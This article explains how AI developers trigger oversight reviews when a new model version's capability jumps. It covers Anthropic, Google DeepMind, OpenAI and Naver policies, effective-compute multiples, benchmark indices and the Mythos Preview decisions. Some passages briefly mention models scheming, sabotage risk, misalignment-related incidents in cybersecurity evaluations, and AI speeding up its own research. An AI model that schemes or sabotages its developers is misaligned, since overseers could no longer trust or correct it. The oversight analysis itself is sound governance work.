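# Triggering oversight by the size of a capability jump between AI model versions

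## How a trigger based on a change in capability works

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the model, attributed this decision mainly to a "striking leap" in hacking ability over earlier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access for defensive security work to a group of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 more organisations.

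The decision rested partly on what the model could do outright (it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers) and partly on a comparison with what came before. A change trigger turns the comparison into a standing rule: when a new version of a model beats an earlier one by a set amount, a review starts. In symbols, the review starts when

C(new) − C(reference) ≥ d

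where C is measured capability, the reference is the earlier model or set of models that serves as the yardstick, and d is the size of gain that counts.

The practical case for such a rule is that thorough testing is slow and expensive. Comparing two models on automated tests takes days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. Closer tests of a specific dangerous skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and experiments with human participants may cost too much to run on every model. A company therefore needs a way to choose which versions to test thoroughly, and the size of the improvement is one possible basis for that choice.

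### What the rule has to specify

The inequality is easy to write down, but whoever writes the rule also has to decide what counts as a new version, which earlier model is the reference, how to measure C, how large d is, who determines whether the gain has reached d, and what happens when it has.

A version is one specific set of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) together with its settings. Two versions with the same product name can differ considerably, because developers keep changing a model after pre-training, the long first stage of training that builds general ability from a huge body of data. Post-training then makes the model useful as an assistant, or better at some kind of work. Fine-tuning, one form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

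A model's capability can also rise without any change to its weights, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) describes. A developer can spend more computation on each answer, for instance by letting the model reason for longer. It can also improve the harness, the software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps, or give the model restricted assets that other users lack. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer may have to update its risk report after any material change in what a model can do. The chapter's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer.

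The word "model" is too coarse to define a change trigger. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model. Only an outside company that modifies the model can create a new one, and only by using more than a third of the original model's computation, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The EU covers the developer's own updates with a duty of continuous assessment. But a change trigger written for "new models" defined this way would never fire on a developer's own update, however much it increased the model's capability.

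The version of a model that testers examine may also differ from the version that customers get. Anthropic ran its slower biology tests of Mythos Preview, which needed human experts or participants, on a snapshot from earlier in training. It used automated scores to argue that the snapshot was comparable with the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum considers such ways of extending results from one snapshot to another not yet reliable.

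C usually comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests with set tasks and a scoring rule. It can be based on a single benchmark, an index built from many, a set of hacking exercises or an experiment with people, and these may give different results for the same pair of models. All of them depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computation and repeated attempts.

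The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the test setup, as Anthropic's own figures show. In one test, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. With the standard harness, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best earlier model, reached a speedup of 190 times, and Mythos Preview reached about double that, at 399 times. But Opus 4.6 had already reached 427 times with an experimental harness, and compared with that result, the new model shows no gain. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models in these tests to a fifth of the text they could take in at once, and it reran the tests on Opus 4.6 to check the old scores. An error in either model's score can distort the change that the trigger relies on, so testers have to keep the conditions equal and give the older model as much help as the new one.

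The size d can be a number fixed in advance or a matter of judgement. Anthropic's safety policy relies on judgement. It requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last general risk report. Specialists at the company write up the test results, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

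In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview met the description, and it published the discussion, which was all the policy required. Withholding the model was a separate decision that the company says did not stem from the policy's requirements. The best-known case of a company holding back a model because of a capability jump was therefore discretionary.

### Three possible references

The reference could be the immediate predecessor, the most capable model already reviewed, or the level expected from past progress. An invented example shows how much these can differ. In January, a company released a version that scored 150 on a general index, after a full review. In April, it released an update that scored 153, without a review. The new version, due in July, scores 157. The company's models have gained 1.5 points a month for years, so the trend from January puts the expected July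 score at 159. The rule sets d at 5 points.

| Reference | Reference score | Gain of the July version | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate predecessor (April) | 153 | 4 | No |
| Most capable reviewed model (January) | 150 | 7 | Yes |
| Level expected from the trend | 159 | −2 | No |

Small changes to the example can change which comparisons trigger a review. If the April release had been a cheap, small model with a score of 145, the July version would have beaten its predecessor by 12 points, and that comparison would also have triggered a review, even though the July version itself was the same. Or suppose the company had finished the 157-point version in February, before any update. The trend stood at 151.5 then, so all three comparisons would have triggered a review.

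The reviewed model seems the natural model to compare against if the worry is stale evidence, because it is the last one anyone examined closely. Anthropic's policy works this way, which is why the company compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest risk report. The EU code's "safe reference model" is a similar idea. Such a model must either have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code came out, and the developer must know it well. A new model can qualify for lighter treatment if, among other conditions, it scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks.

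A trigger based on a trend addresses a different worry, which is surprise. It can detect acceleration, but it doesn't fire during fast progress if that pace is usual. In the table, it doesn't fire for a version seven points above the last one reviewed. Anthropic also ran a check of this kind on Mythos Preview and found the model above its earlier trend.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) writes the trend version as a rate, in a proposal aimed at AI that speeds up a company's own progress. If C is the capability of successive models and t their release dates, the rate for model n is

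r(n) = (C(n) − C(n−1)) / (t(n) − t(n−1))

and the threshold is five times a baseline rate, measured over at least three months. Where releases come more often than that, the comparison reaches back over several of them until it spans three months. Without some minimum, a trivial gain between two releases a few days apart would look like an explosion. For the invented company, with its 1.5 points a month, a version three months after the last would have to gain 22.5 points. That is an alarm for something extraordinary and would be of little use for routine decisions about testing.

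The baseline for comparison can also come from outside the company. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from bank regulation, proposes a "Capability Surge Index" that tracks the rate of progress across a designated group of leading developers, partly because a moving threshold would make it harder for companies to time their releases around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes a definition that counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model, from any developer, that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

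### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Two better-known kinds of rule also start reviews. A compute threshold is based on an input, and applies once a model's training has used a fixed amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A capability threshold is based on a level of capability, and triggers review or safeguards once a model can do a certain thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, regardless of what earlier versions could do.

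Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as a first filter because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Measuring it doesn't require testing the model. But compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also recommends it only as a first filter. A better harness or longer reasoning can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute, so a compute threshold misses these gains.

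A capability threshold would detect these gains if testers measured the model again, but it doesn't take earlier scores into account. If the threshold is 160 on the invented index, the July version stays below it despite scoring seven points higher than the last reviewed model. The next version, at 160, triggers it with a gain of three. A change trigger can catch the July version, but it needs two trustworthy measurements where a capability threshold needs one.

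### Why look at change at all

The main argument for such a trigger is that evidence of a system's safety can go out of date. Developers increasingly set out their reasons for thinking a system safe in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence attached. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that each retraining, new tool or software update may alter the risks and invalidate earlier evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case in which the developer argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims without its developers knowing. The developer was also working to build many of the abilities that the argument relied on the model lacking. The reviewers concluded that such a case should specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

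Capability gains most obviously undermine arguments that a model cannot do something. Anthropic used to cite its models' failures on a set of automated research tasks as evidence that the models could not greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the thresholds set by top human performance on every task, and the company says the set no longer provides that evidence.

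Evidence of good behaviour also goes out of date, though less obviously. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is its best-behaved model to date but probably also poses the greatest risk from misbehaviour. People give a stronger model harder work, wider access and less supervision, so a rare lapse can do more damage. A clean record from a weaker model in a smaller job is little guide to that risk. Before Anthropic first used Mythos Preview widely inside the company, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, which it had never done for an earlier model.

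A company could review every change, regardless of size. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an imaginary company that does this. Any switch of the underlying model, even from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, suspends the AI system's right to merge code until someone has validated the new version. This rule is simple, but burdensome for a developer that updates often. Setting a larger d avoids some of these reviews, on the uncertain assumption that small changes leave the old evidence mostly valid.

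The trigger can err in both directions, because d measures how much a model's capability has changed without accounting for how close the model is to a dangerous level. A large overall gain may be harmless in a given field. Mythos Preview was much more capable overall, yet Anthropic judged its profile for known biological and chemical weapons effectively similar to that of earlier models, and it did worse than Opus 4.6 on one automated biology test. A small gain may also be important. The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest improvements without deeper testing when a model is far from a worrying level, but warns that near such a level a slight rise in a benchmark score can mean real progress towards it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a modest gain on a general benchmark can have large consequences in a particular setting, depending on the system's tools and permissions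 there. A new skill, such as operating a computer, may call for its own assessment even if the model's benchmark scores go down.

The usual answer is to use the trigger alongside capability thresholds. The Forum describes developers who decide in advance that a certain gain in capability, or a certain length of time, will trigger a fuller assessment, no matter how distant the danger appears. They do this in case the benchmarks missed some abilities.

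Timing is still a problem, because somebody has to measure a jump before it can trigger anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down one company's policy for tying later risk assessments to new capabilities or a material rise in performance. It argues that by the time the company notices a jump, the jump may be too large for its safeguards to handle, and that the company would do better to test at frequent, regular intervals.

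## Rules of this kind in AI companies' safety policies

The early change triggers were numerical. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, voluntarily committing to test its models for catastrophic risks and to strengthen its safeguards as the models improved. Other companies followed, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, the non-profit that proposed such policies, lists twelve developers that have one.

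### Multiples of effective compute

These policies set how often a company repeats its tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training run. OpenAI chose a twofold increase in its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Naver, a South Korean internet company, requires a test every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold.

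Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that trains with three times the computation, using methods three times as efficient, has increased effective compute ninefold. In practice, the developer uses the relationship between computation and test scores in earlier models to estimate how much more computation the old methods would have needed to match the new model's score. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines a K-fold increase as the improvement that K times the baseline's training computation would have produced.

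The conversion gives a multiple a meaning that it lacks for raw scores. A model that answers 30% of a test's questions correctly can't improve sixfold on that test, while a sixfold gain from 0.5% to 3% may be trivial. Applying a rule about a sixfold gain in "performance", such as Naver's, requires some conversion like this.

Anthropic's first policy also included a sixfold safety buffer to cover the time between tests. If tests showed that a model would stay below a dangerous level even with six times the effective compute, the company could scale up fourfold before testing again and still have a margin. But this worked only if the company could predict how abilities would grow over the next sixfold increase in compute, which Anthropic turned out to be unable to do with confidence.

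In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy turned the schedule into an explicit comparison between models, and this rule remained through version 2.2. Anthropic first did a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model qualified if its gain on automated tests in risk-relevant fields was equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order an assessment at any time. Otherwise Anthropic didn't have to test further.

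The change trigger could affect a release only through the comprehensive assessment it started, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. Staff had to map the likely ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe, test it without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and forecast how its scores would change before the next round of testing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then judged the result. If the evidence didn't show that the model was safely below a capability threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it and upgrade the safeguards.

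Anthropic used the six-month limit as a stopgap because effective compute, as the company defined it, describes gains in pretrained models, and it had no metric for improvements made after pretraining. A large gain from two months of post-training could therefore have escaped a full assessment unless the Responsible Scaling Officer intervened. Anthropic also described effective compute as a fairly new concept and an open research question, and kept the option of replacing it.

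### The wording now in force

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations unilaterally. It now publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months, and the change trigger applies to models that arrive between reports.

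The wording that Anthropic applied to Mythos Preview comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which compared a new model with those in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic revised this comparison in May. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the rule applies only if the new model is significantly more capable than every model for which Anthropic has published an analysis of certain risks, in a Risk Report, system card or other document. Those risks concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

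The revision changes which gains count. Under the February wording, the reference stayed the same between Risk Reports. It can now move up with every system card that contains a risk analysis, so a model has to beat the latest such release by a significant margin. This affects whether small updates can add up to that margin. The clause's list of risks also omits hacking, although a jump in hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos Preview. Such a jump could still make a model "significantly more capable" overall.

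A separate clause covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model already analysed publicly. This clause compares risk, which depends on the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards as well as the model's capabilities. The 30 days run from the determination, not from when staff start using the model, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

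Google DeepMind switched from numerical to qualitative triggers sooner. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the company said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and also any of them that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models". *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a more detailed procedure and drops the word "exceptional". Every new frontier model gets a "critical capability assessment", the company's full test for dangerous abilities, before its first external deployment, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. The trigger based on a change in capabilities applies to later versions, meaning those whose abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run.

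After a post-training run, staff compare the new version with the last fully assessed checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the model) on origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores. A new assessment is due if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance, and the company also believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

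That last condition connects the trigger to the argument about stale evidence. A large gain in translation, for example, needn't prompt a new biology test. The drawback is that the company has to decide both whether a gain is material and whether it matters for a given test. General benchmarks may also miss a narrow gain in a dangerous field. Google DeepMind allows for quick versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, but doesn't require them.

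| Rule | Reference | Gain that counts | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Last model to have a comprehensive assessment | 4× effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Set by the numbers, but the Responsible Scaling Officer can order an assessment anyway | Comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, public models | All models with a public analysis of the listed risks | "Significantly more capable"; no number | Anthropic, with the Responsible Scaling Officer ruling on interpretation | Published risk analysis |
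| Anthropic, version 3.4, internal models | All models with a public analysis of the relevant risks | Significantly greater risk from misalignment or automated research; no number | As for public models | Published risk analysis within 30 days of the determination |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Last checkpoint to have a full assessment | New capabilities or a material gain that could undermine the case for accepting the risks; no number | Google DeepMind, with no named role | New critical capability assessment |

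OpenAI also dropped its twofold rule in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The company evaluates every frontier model it plans to release, regardless of the size of the capability gain. The framework also covers AI agents, including those used only within OpenAI, if they represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. An internal group of safety specialists reviews the results and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Of the four companies, only Naver has a rule with a multiple, and it is harder to interpret than the multiples the others used.

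### Why the numbers went

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it explained why it was extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In an account of the policy's first year, it admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that staff had used the extra time to get more out of the models in testing (Anthropic, 2026). It concluded that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

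Anthropic hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't support a confident prediction. It relied instead on observation and rough estimates, and replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts. It also dropped a rule that had set elicitation effort at 1% of compute, reasoning that specific methods go out of date as research advances.

These are good reasons to distrust the particular numbers. False precision can do harm if a company treats 3.9 times as safe and 4.1 times as dangerous. But Anthropic also argued that the missing buffer posed little risk because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The assumption of smooth improvement looks weaker now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its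 argument about misalignment that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Sudden change makes numerical forecasts more valuable, although harder to produce.

Google DeepMind's shorter explanation is that the science of risk assessment is still developing, so assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The company has also removed a number from a related rule. Its 2025 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the 2026 version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic has kept a doubling in its own threshold for automated research.

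Critics reply that nobody outside the company can check a word like "significantly". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of that policy, calls the update an improvement overall but its governance section thin, and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same objection applies to Anthropic's clause. If the company decides that a gain isn't significant, it doesn't have to publish an analysis, and outsiders can't point to any rule it has broken.

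Under the old rules, Anthropic could recognise, report and explain its three-day delay as a breach, even though the breach was minor and probably improved the tests. It is hard to imagine a similar admission about "significantly more capable", because the phrase sets no clear threshold that the company could find it had crossed.

The old rules were only partly transparent to the public. Outsiders could check the timing of tests if the company disclosed it, but they could hardly check effective compute, which depends on training details and scaling data that companies keep private. Anthropic still lists the architecture, cost and size of its models among the details that external reviewers must not disclose. The numerical rule mostly helped people with inside access, such as employees and auditors, who could compare a measurement with a limit.

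Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews the company's compliance about once a year. But that review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. The reviewer could check whether Anthropic had made a determination about a model but would have no standard for judging it wrong. An employee who wanted to report a violation would have the same difficulty.

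How much the trigger's vagueness matters depends on what the trigger leads to. In 2024 it could lead by stages to stronger safeguards, so a company under commercial pressure had a reason to find that a gain was small. Today Anthropic's trigger leads to a published analysis. For a public model this takes little extra work, since the company normally issues a system card anyway and can put the analysis there, so I expect few disputes about these models. The vagueness is a bigger problem for internal models, because there may be no system card and outsiders may not know the model exists.

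Version 3.4 requires an analysis only when the company decides that a gain in capability is significant. A company could keep its flexibility and make these decisions easier to check by also publishing its decisions that a gain was not significant, with the scores behind them. Readers could then see what size of gain it had treated as insignificant and compare its decisions over time.

### Decisions about models in 2026

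The first case of the year came from a promise Anthropic made outside its main policy. The company had a capability threshold for models that could fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers, but it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached it without relying on subjective judgements. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each later frontier model "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5 in capability. In February 2026 it published such a report for Opus 4.6, while maintaining that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

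In this case, the company switched to a change trigger because it could no longer measure a fixed level with confidence. It's easier to tell that one model is better than another than to tell whether either could replace a junior researcher. The promise also used a fixed reference, Opus 4.5, so a series of small improvements would eventually add up to enough to require a report. "Clearly" was as undefined as "significantly", but because the reference was fixed, the vagueness mainly affected when the first report was due.

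Mythos Preview followed in April. A later release showed that whether hacking ability appears to have jumped can depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic reported that the model substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking evaluations, but only that it met or exceeded the performance of Mythos 5, its direct predecessor.

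The card also describes a change in assessed risk that had little to do with capability. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed this to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A trigger that responds only to capability gains would miss such a change, so the regular Risk Reports are a useful backup. Anthropic had already discussed the matter in its August report.

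In November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and reached different conclusions about the model and about the company's overall progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes two documents that Anthropic produced a day apart. In the system card, the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met its threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an amendment to its prospectus, filed on November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true. The policy's threshold covers acceleration that the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

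The two judgements are still awkward for a trigger that compares one released model with another, because the company's most consequential finding of the year rested on a forecast and concerned models it had not yet released. Outsiders also disagreed with the assessment of the model itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz titled one part of a review of the card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2" (contents list, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Most critics would use milder language, but a reader with only the published card has no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

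Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. The pause, which chief executive Dario Amodei announced in an essay, went well beyond what the company's change triggers require.

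## Combining many benchmarks into one score and a trend

The argument over Mythos 5.2 was about the rate of progress, and calculating a rate requires a scale that covers models from different years. Raw benchmark scores are a poor scale because a ten-point gain near the top of a test does not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain in the middle.

As models improve, their scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near zero while the test is too hard, then climb, then flatten when only the hardest questions remain. On the logistic curve, the usual mathematical model of this shape, a model needs 0.41 units more ability to go from 50% to 60%. Going from 85% to 95% takes 1.21 units, about three times as much, and going from 89% to 99% takes 2.5. A trigger set at ten points would therefore fire for a modest improvement on a test where models score around 50% and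 miss a much larger improvement on a test they have nearly mastered. Once two models both score 100%, the test shows no difference between them.

However carefully its questions are chosen, a single benchmark has to trade range against precision. According to the essay *a benchmark is a sensor*, a test of 1,000 equally hard questions is very sensitive to small differences, but only among models near that level. Spreading the same questions over many levels of difficulty widens the range but makes the results noisier, because fewer questions fall at each level. Combining many benchmarks can avoid this trade-off if researchers can estimate how hard each one is relative to the others.

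### A common scale for models and tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with a method close to item response theory, which places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Their model is one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

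C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

These three quantities cannot be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds.

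Many solutions fit equally well, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the scale by giving one older test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees of temperature.

An invented example shows how the method can compare models that never took the same test. An old model scored 73% on an easy test, and a new model scored 50% on a hard one. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the tests are three units apart. The old model is one unit above the easy test and the new model is three units above the easy test, so the new model is two units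 ahead. This comparison depends on the third model's scores, so if its testers used a weak harness on the hard test, the new model's calculated lead is wrong.

On the fitted scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best score at each date rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the roughly straight line over time wasn't built into it, and a trend-based trigger can use that line as a baseline. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of the score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026.

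A single score hides how a model's ability varies between fields. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse. A large jump in one field can leave the index almost unchanged, so some testers build separate indices for fields such as hacking. The method also uses each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. The newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models do well on them yet.

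The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that modelling assumptions determine how far apart two scores are. IQ scores have the same problem, since the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Test makers also design benchmarks around the models they have, so an apparent acceleration may come partly from the tests. These problems matter little when comparing two neighbouring models, but they matter more for a trend, which requires a point gained in 2023 to mean the same as a point gained in 2026.

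### Months ahead of trend, and the slope ratio

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the models score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 125. The first four scores rise by 10 points a year. On that trend, the fifth model would have scored 120, and the company would have reached 125 six months later, so the fifth model is six months ahead of trend.

The slope ratio describes the same jump as a change of pace, dividing the recent rate of gain by the earlier rate. To calculate it, an analyst picks a break in the series and fits a separate line on each side. With the break at the fourth model, the earlier slope is 10 points a year and the later slope is 20, so the ratio is 2. With the break at the third model, the later line covers the scores 110, 115 and 125 and has a slope of 15, so the ratio is 1.5. Whether these five scores meet a rule that requires a doubling therefore depends on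 where the analyst puts the break.

The two measures also react differently to what happens next:

| Change to the example | Latest model's lead over the trend | Slope ratio, break at the fourth model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2 |
| The fifth model arrives three months early | 9 months | 4 |
| A sixth model follows after six months and scores 130 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| A sixth model follows after six months and scores 135 | 12 months | 2 |

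Releasing the same model three months early doubles the slope ratio, because the later line covers only three months. The last two rows show how a single jump differs from a lasting change of pace. After a single jump, the lead stays at six months and the ratio falls towards 1 as more models are released. If the pace really has doubled, the ratio stays the same and the lead keeps growing. With only five models, an analyst can't tell which is happening.

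The lead in months seems the better measure for a trigger that decides whether to review one version, because it responds at once and doesn't depend on where the analyst puts a break in the trend. A rule about the pace of progress needs the slope ratio, which means little without data from several models.

Ho and colleagues tested the slope ratio on simulated data, using a program that also chose where to place the break. When the rate of progress doubled for all models and the data were moderately noisy, the program detected the change within two to three months. But when the rate hadn't changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag cases for investigation.

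They also ran it on the real scores, and it placed a break in April 2024, when the leading models' rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. That was several months before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common. AI probably did little of the research behind that acceleration, so a near-doubling doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development.

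### Mythos Preview and the doubling threshold

Anthropic uses the slope ratio for a capability threshold in its safety policy. Under the version in force in April 2026, a model reached the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The company wants the threshold to catch an early feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

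The cause of a speedup matters as well as the rate, because more staff or more computation could also double a company's pace. Anthropic therefore uses the index mainly to rule out a speedup caused by AI, because if progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it. This is reasonable as long as the other inputs hold up. If hiring or the supply of chips slowed while AI took over more of the work, the trend could stay straight and hide the feedback loop.

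For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks and models link the internal scores with the external ones, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. For the trend, Anthropic used only the best-scoring configuration of each of its own models and dropped models that didn't beat their predecessors, which left very few points.

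Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The higher figure depends on two models released about two months apart, so it has the same weakness as the early release in the table.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain. The company refitted the whole statistical model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and calculated its error bars from the spread of the results. The bars were large for Mythos Preview because most benchmarks were too easy to measure it precisely. Even so, they probably understate the uncertainty. For a simple average of independent tests, the spread across random 80% samples is only about half the usual standard error, and resampling cannot show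 how the score would change with benchmarks the company never collected.

Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the result held. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a lot. So there was decent evidence of some acceleration, though the evidence on whether it had reached a doubling was weak. Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold on the cause of the acceleration, and gave four reasons.

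Anthropic's most direct evidence was that people had made the advances it could identify. The company interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time hadn't helped significantly. That would nearly settle the matter, but Anthropic kept the details confidential and showed more only to outside reviewers, so readers have to take the claim on trust.

Anthropic also pointed out that even if AI had caused the bend in the trend, the cause would be the earlier models that helped build Mythos Preview. This is correct, but it means the index can't show either that the new model is over the threshold or that it is under it, because the threshold is about what the model will do next.

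Another reason was that progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because testing new ideas also takes computation. In an internal survey, staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up progress less than twofold, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. It didn't publish the figures behind the calculation.

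Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a much smaller speed-up in labour would double overall progress. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training computation, so Cotra estimates that algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. If experiments depend equally on labour and computation, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the required labour speed-up at four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten times later, as the easy ideas run out. Under the same assumptions, a fourfold speed-up in labour makes progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin than the company suggested.

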